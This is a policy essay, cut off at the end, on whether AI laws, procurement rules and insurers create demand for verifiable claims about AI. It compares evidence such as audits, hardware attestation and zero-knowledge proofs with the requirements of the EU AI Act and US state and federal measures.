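# Can AI regulation create a market for verifiable claims about AI?

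## What a verifiable AI claim is and who might pay for one

Companies that build artificial intelligence make many statements about it, such as how much computing power went into a model, what data it learned from, and which safety tests it passed. Outsiders usually cannot check these statements. A verifiable claim is a statement about an AI system that comes with evidence an outsider can check without taking the developer's word. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and several dozen colleagues from AI companies, universities and think tanks, is an early statement of the idea. It argues that the ethics principles AI developers had published were not binding, and that outsiders could not tell whether a company kept to them. It asks developers to make falsifiable statements instead, and to supply evidence and arguments that bear on how likely those statements are to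 be true. The evidence need not make a claim certain, but people's confidence in the claim should match the evidence for it.

One such claim is that a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. US state laws use 10^26 operations as the threshold that defines a frontier developer, a company that trains the largest general-purpose models, so a company may have good reason to want people to believe the claim. It is also fairly easy to state precisely. Brundage and colleagues point out that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than the general ones the public cares about, such as safety, and a count of operations is very narrow. The count can still be ambiguous, though. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, a project may mix several kinds of chip, and if the model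 was built from an earlier one, somebody has to decide whether the earlier training belongs in the total.

### The evidence for one claim

The company that makes the claim is the prover. The verifier is the party the prover has to convince, which could be a regulator, a customer, an insurer or a foreign government.

The easiest thing for a prover to provide is a signed statement. A company officer states a figure, and the verifier's only assurance is the penalty for lying. By the definition above, this is a claim but not yet a verifiable one. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a UN Scientific Advisory Board brief by independent scientists, similarly says that the self-reporting required by recent legislation does not replace outside checks.

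An auditor's report backs the figure with a second party's judgement. The auditor might read the training records, compare them with the bills for computing time and question the engineers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who uncovers work an organisation had not mentioned by noticing that it has more computing power available than it reported using on the project. This kind of bookkeeping is called compute accounting, and it looks for undeclared compute, meaning chips or workloads that the prover has not reported to the verifier. The verifier relies on the auditor's competence and independence, and on the records being genuine. The prover has to show the auditor confidential material.

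Tamper-evident logs let a verifier detect changes to a company's training records. During training, software logs what happens and gives the verifier a commitment to each entry. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a model, a dataset or a log entry that doesn't disclose its contents. If the company edits an entry later, the fingerprint no longer matches. This doesn't help with a training run that nobody logged, and the entries could be false from the start because the company's own software wrote them.

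Hardware can do part of that job. Some processors, including the newest AI chips, contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Such a chip can issue an attestation, a signed message stating which software it is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, explains that the advantage is that the user gets this information from the chip rather than from its operator. Every attestation relies on a root of trust, the key or component whose integrity all later checks depend on, and often the chip maker holds it. An attestation of this kind identifies software but does not count operations, so the verifier still has to work out the total from the program and the length of the run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees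 for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that could verify or cap the total, but warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

The most demanding form of evidence is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that a given training program, run on data to which it had committed, produces a particular model in fewer than 10^26 operations. The verifier would then have to trust only the mathematics, not the company, the auditor or the chip. However, Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, despite steady progress funded by blockchain applications.

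### Derived demand

Demand for evidence about AI is what economists call derived demand. People want the evidence only for the sake of something else, as builders want cement because people want houses. Someone will buy a proof of training compute, for example, only when a law, a contract or an insurance policy makes it worth more than it costs.

A developer deciding whether to buy a proof will compare its cost with that of the cheapest other evidence the verifier would accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contract is worth $5 million to a developer, a signed statement costs $10,000 to prepare, and a hardware-backed proof costs $400,000. If the customer accepts either, the developer will sign the statement and save $390,000, and it would do the same if the contract were worth $50 million. If the customer accepts only the proof, the developer will pay for it, even at ten times the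 price. Raising the value of the contract therefore does little to increase demand for proofs as long as customers accept a signed statement.

Besides the fee, verification carries a risk of exposing trade secrets and sometimes reduces performance. In one early test that Brundage and colleagues cite, training a small image classifier inside a processor's protected area took 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data, compared with 12.3 minutes outside it, and the trained model was 1.6 percentage points less accurate.

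"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" warned in 2020 that having ways to check claims does not ensure that consumers, citizens or policymakers will ask for such checks. People who say they value privacy still use products that invade it, because the products are convenient or familiar. The paper concluded that regulation would have to make developers provide evidence for their important claims.

Other spending, such as spending on audits, is easily mistaken for demand for verifiable claims. Audit buyers want somebody's examination and opinion, which an accountant, a lawyer or a safety engineer can provide using interviews and documents. A law that requires audits may therefore create a large profession without leading anyone to buy a cryptographic proof.

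Demand for confidentiality comes from customers who want to keep their data from the company whose machines they rent. A hospital that sends patient records to a model in somebody else's data centre, for example, pays for confidential computing, the main commercial use of trusted execution environments. It receives attestations with the service because it needs to know that the protection is switched on. The cloud company is the prover and its customer is the verifier. The claim is about one customer's data, not how many operations went into training the model, but the purchase still pays for chips that can produce attestations.

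Demand for proofs in the strict sense comes from provers who have to convince someone who won't trust either them or an auditor. That demand is currently tiny, at least where the sceptic is another state. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton (2026) estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical research into AI verification for international coordination, and that about 15 engineers work on it full time. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that builds such tools, and is asking the British government for more investment, so his estimate deserves some caution. But the field would still be very small if the figure were wrong by a factor of five.

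### Why people who work on agreements between states care

A government that restrains only its own AI developers may weaken its industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Each government would therefore like the others to be bound too, and to know that they are complying. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare this position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Being able to check compliance changes which deals are possible. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and European researchers, expect that verification could widen the range of risks on which the US and China cooperate.

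Verification can take a long time to develop. Scientists worked on verifying nuclear arms for many years, and at considerable scale, before the United States and the Soviet Union relied on the results in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For AI, Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a small number of key data centres verifiable, to a politically workable standard, in about a year. Sturdier systems that cover more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. If the plan depends on new features inside the chips, it would take several more years for those chips to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock. Expert opinion on all of this is unsettled. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for hardware that states could use to verify each other's claims range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

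Governments make agreements when politics allows. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. A channel through which the two governments would warn each other of serious AI incidents, under discussion since September, was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The military promise is an extreme case, since Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the hardest to verify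 of those they examined, and expect only limited progress even after five years of serious work. Tools built for other customers might help with rules about what happens inside data centres, which Harack and colleagues think could become verifiable in that time.

That possibility explains much of the interest in audit laws and procurement rules among people mainly concerned with treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many methods for checking a foreign developer also work for a domestic one. Commercial customers could bring the field money, which it lacks, especially for hardware. Brundage and colleagues explain that security features on specialised AI chips need new investment with every design, and that the cost per chip falls only if the maker sells a great many. Customers could also put the tools to use outside the laboratory,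 which would help show how strong they are because attackers would find their faults. By 2020, researchers had already broken some of the assumptions behind protected areas on ordinary processors.

The trials so far are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the company's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips and a test site at the startup Lucid Computing. At the test site, a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Milton reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

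### The argument for starting with commercial tools

States may need verification before they have built it, but they could begin with what companies already sell. Ben Harack, the Oxford researcher who led the 2025 study of international agreements, makes this case in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. He writes that confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started with verification". Industry designed it for commercial purposes, and recent generations of Nvidia's AI chips already include it. It lets one party run a program on private data and show the result to another, who can be sure that the agreed program ran on the agreed data but never sees the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic have demonstrated this together. They inspected the code jointly,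 then ran it on private data from more than one of the organisations. Harack thinks others could apply the method at scale today.

Harack argues that verification would benefit several groups. Regulators would get credible information about how developers build and run their models. Auditors, who mostly have to query a model from outside, could safely examine its training data or internal parameters. Customers could learn exactly which model is answering them. Developers could spend less on compliance by using one set of tools to show that they meet corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements. Harack and colleagues had earlier argued that companies also have a reason to help because shared verification standards make it more likely that different countries' rules will be compatible. Because so many groups would benefit, Harack expects considerable incentives to build these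 tools. He would develop a first version from existing technology while research on a stronger one continues for a few years.

He writes that confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. But its designers did not have the great powers in mind as attackers, and he writes that it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

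Ammann and Dalrymple see demand for verifiable claims throughout the AI economy. They say developers want to make credible claims without giving away their methods, data-centre operators want to prove that nobody has tampered with the work they host, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. They compare the situation to the used-car trade before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant to buy because they suspected that cars were in worse condition than sellers admitted. The odometer let sellers prove how far a car had travelled. On this analogy, a seller pays for proof without a law requiring it, because proof brings in buyers. The uses they list include proving how much compute went into a model.

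Ammann and Dalrymple disagree with Harack about supply. Harack would have commercial use begin with chips already on sale, while Ammann and Dalrymple want new hardware on the chip itself. They doubt that the market will produce it unaided, because no company in the industry has the necessary combination of skills, resources and incentives, especially in time for the data centres that will be built in the next few years. They ask for a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to develop a working prototype in the open and get the industry to agree on standards. Companies would then take over, so commercial use would begin only after public money had paid for the design.

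## Reading an AI law for the evidence it requires

Harack expects shared tools to lower the cost of compliance, but they can do so only if domestic law requires, or at least accepts, the kind of evidence they produce. To find out whether a law does, it helps to ask whether it requires a check by an outsider, who pays for that check, what evidence satisfies the requirement, whether the authority can look for itself, and when the duty takes effect.

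A developer that is allowed to vouch for itself has no legal reason to pay for stronger evidence, and one whose duty begins in 2028 has little reason to pay for it yet. Officials also have less use for a proof if the law lets them inspect the training data and test the model themselves, because a proof is most valuable to people who can't do either.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places heavy duties on two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists one group by use, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and law enforcement. The other is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a company must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements.

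These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The legislators did this because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

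For most uses listed in Annex III, the company assesses itself. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for everything on the list except biometrics. Under this procedure, described in Annex VI, the company checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then declares that the AI system complies. The procedure doesn't involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state designates to carry out conformity assessments. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to write extensive documentation, but it won't need outside approval before it starts selling.

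Companies that make biometric systems, such as face recognition, may also examine themselves if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has checked against the Act, and the Commission issues common specifications in their place. If neither exists, or if the company has followed a standard only in part, it must go to a notified body. So as more standards appear, fewer biometric systems will need an outside check. But Article 43 also allows the Commission to move other Annex III uses to notified bodies by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the Act. The Commission must first consider how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies exist.

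AI in products follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body. The Omnibus confirms that where product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer can also do so for products that contain high-risk AI.

Under Annex VII, a company applies to one notified body of its choice, at its own cost. The body examines the company's documentation and quality management system. Where its task requires it, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. If the company's tests don't satisfy the body, it runs its own. It can visit the premises where the company develops the system, and it carries out periodic audits. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after every other reasonable means of checking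 has failed.

Annex VII relies on document review, testing and site visits, and mentions neither attestation nor cryptographic proof. A company could still offer either, because the notified body may ask for "further evidence", a phrase broad enough to include a proof if the body's staff know how to assess it. A company that wants to keep its parameters private has a reason to volunteer a proof, since the body would have no grounds for asking to see the parameters if the proof settled the matter.

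Attestation would be more useful after the assessment. A certificate must contain the data needed to identify the system, and the company must report changes that could affect compliance, but between audits the notified body mostly depends on those reports to learn that the system has changed. If the certificate contained a commitment to the approved model, and the machines running it produced attestations, a customer or official could check at any time that the system in use was the approved one. Annex VII would permit this but doesn't require it.

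The Omnibus makes a similar claim valuable to companies that examine themselves. If a type of system is on the market before the new start date, the company can keep selling it free of the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. In 2029 an official may want to know whether a product still has its 2027 design. A dated commitment that the company deposited with someone else in 2027 would help show that the files are the same, and it costs almost nothing to make.

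### Standards and logs

Harmonised standards could make such evidence routine. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews them and, if they reflect the law accurately, has them referenced in the EU's Official Journal.

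The work is well behind schedule. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the original deadline of April 2025 was moved to August 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC chose an exceptional shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

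The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The rest were still in development that month, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, which was reporting on a note from the European Parliament's research service. A list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal for standards, includes drafts on risk management and a framework for trustworthy AI.

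EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for what and how staff deal with faults. An assessor can judge that from documents and visits. A requirement for cryptographic evidence would fit more naturally into a technical standard, especially one on logging.

Article 12 shows how much such a standard could add. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the system works after sale. For remote biometric identification, the log must at least give the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require a signature on the log, or a commitment lodged with an outsider. A company could dishonestly alter its records after an accident, and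 the altered file could still have everything on that list.

The usual contents of the logs may also be a problem. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logging covers inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system over who is responsible for what. If so, a tamper-evident log of the same data would still leave out much of what an investigator needs.

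### What EU authorities can see for themselves

Once a high-risk system is on sale, Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities, which police products, full access to the company's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. They can also see the source code if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article allows remote access "through application programming interfaces", which are software connections between computer systems, or through other technical means, but it does not mention attestation or proofs.

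Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. No notified body has to approve the model before release. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, point out that the law gives regulators, downstream companies and the public different amounts of detail. They think the Commission's template for the public summary is weak because it relies on narrative description and leaves developers many choices about disclosure. They warn that the result may be formal transparency "without functional verifiability". For example, a novelist who reads such a summary may not be able to tell whether her books were in the training data.

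The Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, who risk fines if their answers are incomplete or misleading, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If the information isn't enough, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so, with access to the source code where needed. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers that include on-site inspection.

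*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights, the parameters learned in training, and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Where necessary to protect the evaluation, it can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. A developer that keeps a continuous tamper-evident log as evidence of good conduct might therefore have to leave a gap in it.

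Developers of general-purpose models can also rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. Even if the code recommended attested hardware, developers could therefore comply in some other way.

Since August 2026 the Act has required companies to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable form, though systems already on sale by then have until 2 December 2026. Recital 133 lists cryptographic methods for proving the origin of content among the suitable techniques. This marking requirement is the closest the Act comes to requiring technical evidence that an outsider can check, but the evidence concerns only the content, not how the developer trained or tested the model.

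### The argument that secrecy makes proofs necessary

Advocates of zero-knowledge proofs have an argument that could fill this gap. AI law requires companies to show that their systems comply, but trade secret law protects the models and data that would show it, and data protection law limits the sharing of personal data. A company that opened its files would therefore satisfy AI law at the expense of the other two. Advocates argue that a zero-knowledge proof satisfies all three because it shows compliance and discloses nothing else. In the strongest version of the argument, it is the only way to satisfy all three.

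In *ZKAP*, short for Zero-Knowledge Audit Protocol, the lawyer Radoslavov proposes a system to EU regulators. It would turn selected duties under the AI Act and NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, into mathematical constraints. With every answer, the AI system would also produce a record that nobody could alter later. Regulators and notified bodies would receive proofs, typically smaller than two megabytes, that they could check in milliseconds without seeing the model or the data.

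Radoslavov has filed for patents on the design and is open to licensing it, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He acknowledges that the design has no working prototype and has not been independently reviewed, and he estimates that a software version needs about seven more months of engineering. Two of his dates also don't match the law. He expects the Annex III duties in August 2027, which is four months too early, and he gives August 2026 as the deadline for the Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025.

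Baumann (2025), a law student writing for the LexTech Institute in Switzerland, makes the case without a product to sell. A regulator may need to know that a developer has removed one person's data from a model's training, or that it used no copyrighted work. Baumann writes that a regulator that can't inspect the model has to take the developer's word. A proof would solve this in principle. He concedes that proofs for large models still take substantial resources to produce, and that a proof about copyright would need somebody to define protected material and assemble a reliable reference set of it.

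EU regulators can inspect the model under Articles 74 and 92, so the assumption that they can't is the weak point. Article 78 requires the officials who do so to keep what they learn confidential, and under Recital 167 authorities should carry out their work in a way that protects trade secrets. The implementing regulation extends the duty of confidentiality to outside experts, who must have proper security arrangements. To assess their independence, the Commission looks at any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. When a developer under investigation wants to read unredacted documents in the Commission's file, only named outside lawyers and technical experts may see them, on terms the Commission sets.

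Trade secret law doesn't prevent disclosure either. Margoni and King explain that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure that EU law requires or allows. They also rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data protection case about a person's right to information, in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required an authority to weigh the interests case by case. The case did not concern the AI Act, so its extension to AI is their argument and not yet a ruling. But the general point is hard to dispute, because the Act itself requires disclosure to the authorities.

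The conflict with data protection is also smaller than it looks. For several sensitive uses, including law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, Article 74 requires states to appoint as inspector either their data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. In those cases, the official who reads the personal data may well work for the data protection authority.

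Inspection under confidentiality is therefore a cheap substitute for a proof. The developer gives the inspectors an account and answers their questions, whereas Ammann and Dalrymple consider the kind of proof it would otherwise need far too expensive for AI. A proof would also cover less than an inspection. Radoslavov himself leaves concepts such as reasonableness and proportionality to human judgement, and the Act is full of such concepts. Article 12, for instance, requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. An inspector can judge what is appropriate, but nobody can state it as a mathematical constraint without first making that judgement.

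The secrecy argument is stronger where inspection is slow or risky. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming that basic features of a system are proprietary. A technical check that both sides had agreed in advance could shorten such disputes, although a company that was deliberately stalling would be unlikely to agree to one. Giving inspectors the weights also creates another copy that could be stolen, and a duty of confidentiality deters leaks but can't rule them out. The confidential computing that Harack describes could reduce this risk without a zero-knowledge proof, by letting inspectors test the developer's model without holding a copy. Other remedies need no cryptography. *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, by Spina Alì and Yu, examines the same tension in the draft Act and proposes borrowing solutions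 from the regulation of medicines.

Radoslavov's second argument doesn't depend on secrecy. When a system answers questions continuously for millions of people, human inspectors can sample its behaviour and read its logs, but they can't watch every answer, as an automatic check could. This seems a sounder basis for demand than secrecy, if the check becomes practical to run on every answer.

Secrecy matters most to people who have no right to inspect. Copyright holders get only the public summary. Companies that build on a model get the information they need to comply with the law, but the developer may withhold trade secrets from them. A foreign government gets nothing from the AI Act's inspection powers. All of them must either take somebody's word or get some kind of proof. But the Act gives none of them a right to demand proof, so its secrecy rules alone don't create paying customers for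 it.

### The American laws

The closest the United States comes to mandatory verification is an Illinois law, the first to require audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The law applies to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and its internal controls.

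The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain every deviation. Since one of the developer's main duties is to publish a safety framework and follow it, much of the work will be comparing what the company did with what it said it would do. Auditors can do this with interviews, internal documents and test records. An auditor might accept an attestation that a safety test ran on the same model the company later released, but the summaries of the law don't describe any such requirement. Whether such attestations are used will probably depend on what auditors come to regard as best practice.

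The public will see an opinion about the evidence but not the evidence itself, though lawyers disagree about how much the developer must publish. According to the first Mondaq analysis, within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to another Mondaq analysis, the developer publishes only a high-level summary and gives the authorities a copy of the report on request.

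The developer pays for the audit, and the emergency management agency can also charge large frontier developers fees to cover its costs. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties, and the fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that must hire an auditor. The fines alone give a developer little reason to buy better evidence than its auditor requires.

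The audit also can't catch a company that wrongly treats itself as exempt. A developer that estimates its training run at just below 10^26 operations has no duty to hire an auditor, so no auditor checks the estimate. The attorney general could challenge a false estimate in court, but only if someone suspected it first. A verifiable claim about training compute would be most useful in this case, but the Illinois audit rule doesn't provide one.

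Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires an audit. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Developers write this evidence themselves, so the two laws require little more than a signed statement. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power.

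California has since begun to regulate the auditors. According to a third Mondaq analysis, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that do not require AI companies to be audited. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts audits of AI controls needed for compliance with California law must register with a state agency from 1 January 2029. Auditors must provide a written procedure that refers to the standards of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Each report must set out its scope, results and limitations and include a signed statement on compliance. Certified public accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules. These provisions suggest that AI audits will resemble the work accountants already do, with a professional's signature as the assurance.

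SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of government-approved auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Companies have an incentive to use them because, if somebody sues a company over harm that its AI model caused, such an audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. The agency must also find ways to reuse similar audits that companies already have, such as those under the SOC 2 standard for service providers. This makes compliance cheaper and encourages companies to present existing reports before they pay for new ones.

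On 18 September, Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 brought forward several deadlines. The agency must publish its criteria for approved auditors by 1 May 2027. For the opening of the auditor registry, the Mondaq analysis gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also told the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four stronger measures:

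- approved auditors working inside the laboratories of frontier developers
- independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify
- wider reporting of incidents, including loss of control over a model

The order asked whether these measures would be feasible and effective but didn't impose any of them. The kill switch would come closest to creating demand for technical proof. An auditor can confirm that a company has a written plan for shutting a model down, but the government would want to know that the switch works on every machine running the model. Attested hardware could supply part of that evidence. Auditors inside the laboratories would probably reduce that demand, because they could check directly what a proof would otherwise have to show.

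At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results. According to the National Law Review, it has no legal force and no penalties. It sets no qualifications or methods for the auditors, and it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. The signatories wrote that it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law.

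Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports or evaluations before release. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, noted in an overview published after the accord that none had become law. The FRONTIER Act is also still a bill, so no developer has to produce evidence under it yet. The state laws could change too, because the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

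### The answers side by side

| Law | Is outside checking mandatory? | Who pays? | What evidence satisfies it? | Can the authority look for itself? | From what date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most Annex III uses | No | The company, for its own assessment | Its own documentation, declaration and logs | Yes: documents and data, and source code if other checks fall short | 2 December 2027 |
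| EU AI Act, biometric systems | Yes, unless the company has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The company | A notified body's certificate, or the company's own assessment | Yes, as above | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Often, depending on the law for the product | The company | The assessment that product law prescribes | Yes, as above | 2 August 2028 |
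| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No approval before release, but the AI Office may evaluate | The developer for compliance, the Commission for experts it appoints | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Yes, including source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | The developer, plus state fees | An independent auditor's report | It can obtain the audit report, and the attorney general can sue | 1 January 2028 for audits |
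| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | The company, if it chooses an audit | A signed report from an auditor | The state agency can investigate auditors | 2027 for approval criteria, 1 January 2029 for compulsory registration |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The developer | Published safety framework and incident reports | It receives the developer's reports | 1 January 2027 |
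| White House Accord | No, the commitment is voluntary | The company | An external auditor's or evaluator's assessment, with no set method | No federal agency supervises it | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No, it is a bill | Nobody yet | None yet | Not yet | No date unless it becomes law |

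## What public buyers and insurers ask AI suppliers to show

Most of the laws in the table accept documents that a developer writes or an auditor signs. Public buyers and insurers can ask for more. A government department can refuse to buy a chatbot until the seller shows which model it runs, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company until it has seen test results. Neither has to wait for a legislature, because a department can change its terms in its next contract and an insurer can change them when a policy renews, usually once a year.

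Public buyers have used this freedom mostly to ask for documents, notices and logs. Many insurers have instead prepared to stop covering AI, though a few specialists now sell cover to companies that let someone test their systems.

### American rules for buying AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies spend money. In April 2025, its director told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at a reasonable cost (Vought, 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). The memorandum covers a purchase from market research to the end of the contract. Its directions include monitoring performance and protecting against dependence on one vendor, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

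A companion memorandum on how agencies use AI creates a category of "high-impact" uses, which may affect people's rights or safety. Holland & Knight's *Trump Administration Issues AI Memoranda And Executive Order With Government Contracts Impacts* explains that these uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuous monitoring. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to stop any high-impact use that didn't meet these requirements. The agency is responsible for meeting them, and it can test a chatbot itself and ask the supplier for whatever else it needs. The memorandum therefore allows agencies to ask suppliers for technical evidence but doesn't require it.

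A third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is more specific about what suppliers hand over. Issued in December 2025, it implements an executive order against ideological bias in the large language models that agencies buy. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, guides for users, a way for users to report problems, and model, system or data cards. The cards briefly summarise how the developer trained the model, which risks it found, what it did about them, and how the model scored on standard tests. The developer writes the cards, and the agency has no duty to have anyone check them.

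Vought also told agencies to avoid requirements that would force a vendor to disclose a model's weights or other sensitive technical data, according to the contracting news site ExecutiveGov. Unlike European officials, an American agency that follows this advice can't inspect the model, so it would have reason to want a proof that, for example, the test scores on the card belong to the model it is buying. But under the memorandum, the card is enough. Agencies may request additional information, which could include a proof, but a vendor has little reason to prepare one if it knows other agencies will accept a card. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027.

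### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from. Its new clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, is the most detailed set of contract terms for AI in the federal government. GSA issued it on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before holding a formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Federal documents from this period may use the term "super intelligence", which replaced "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September.

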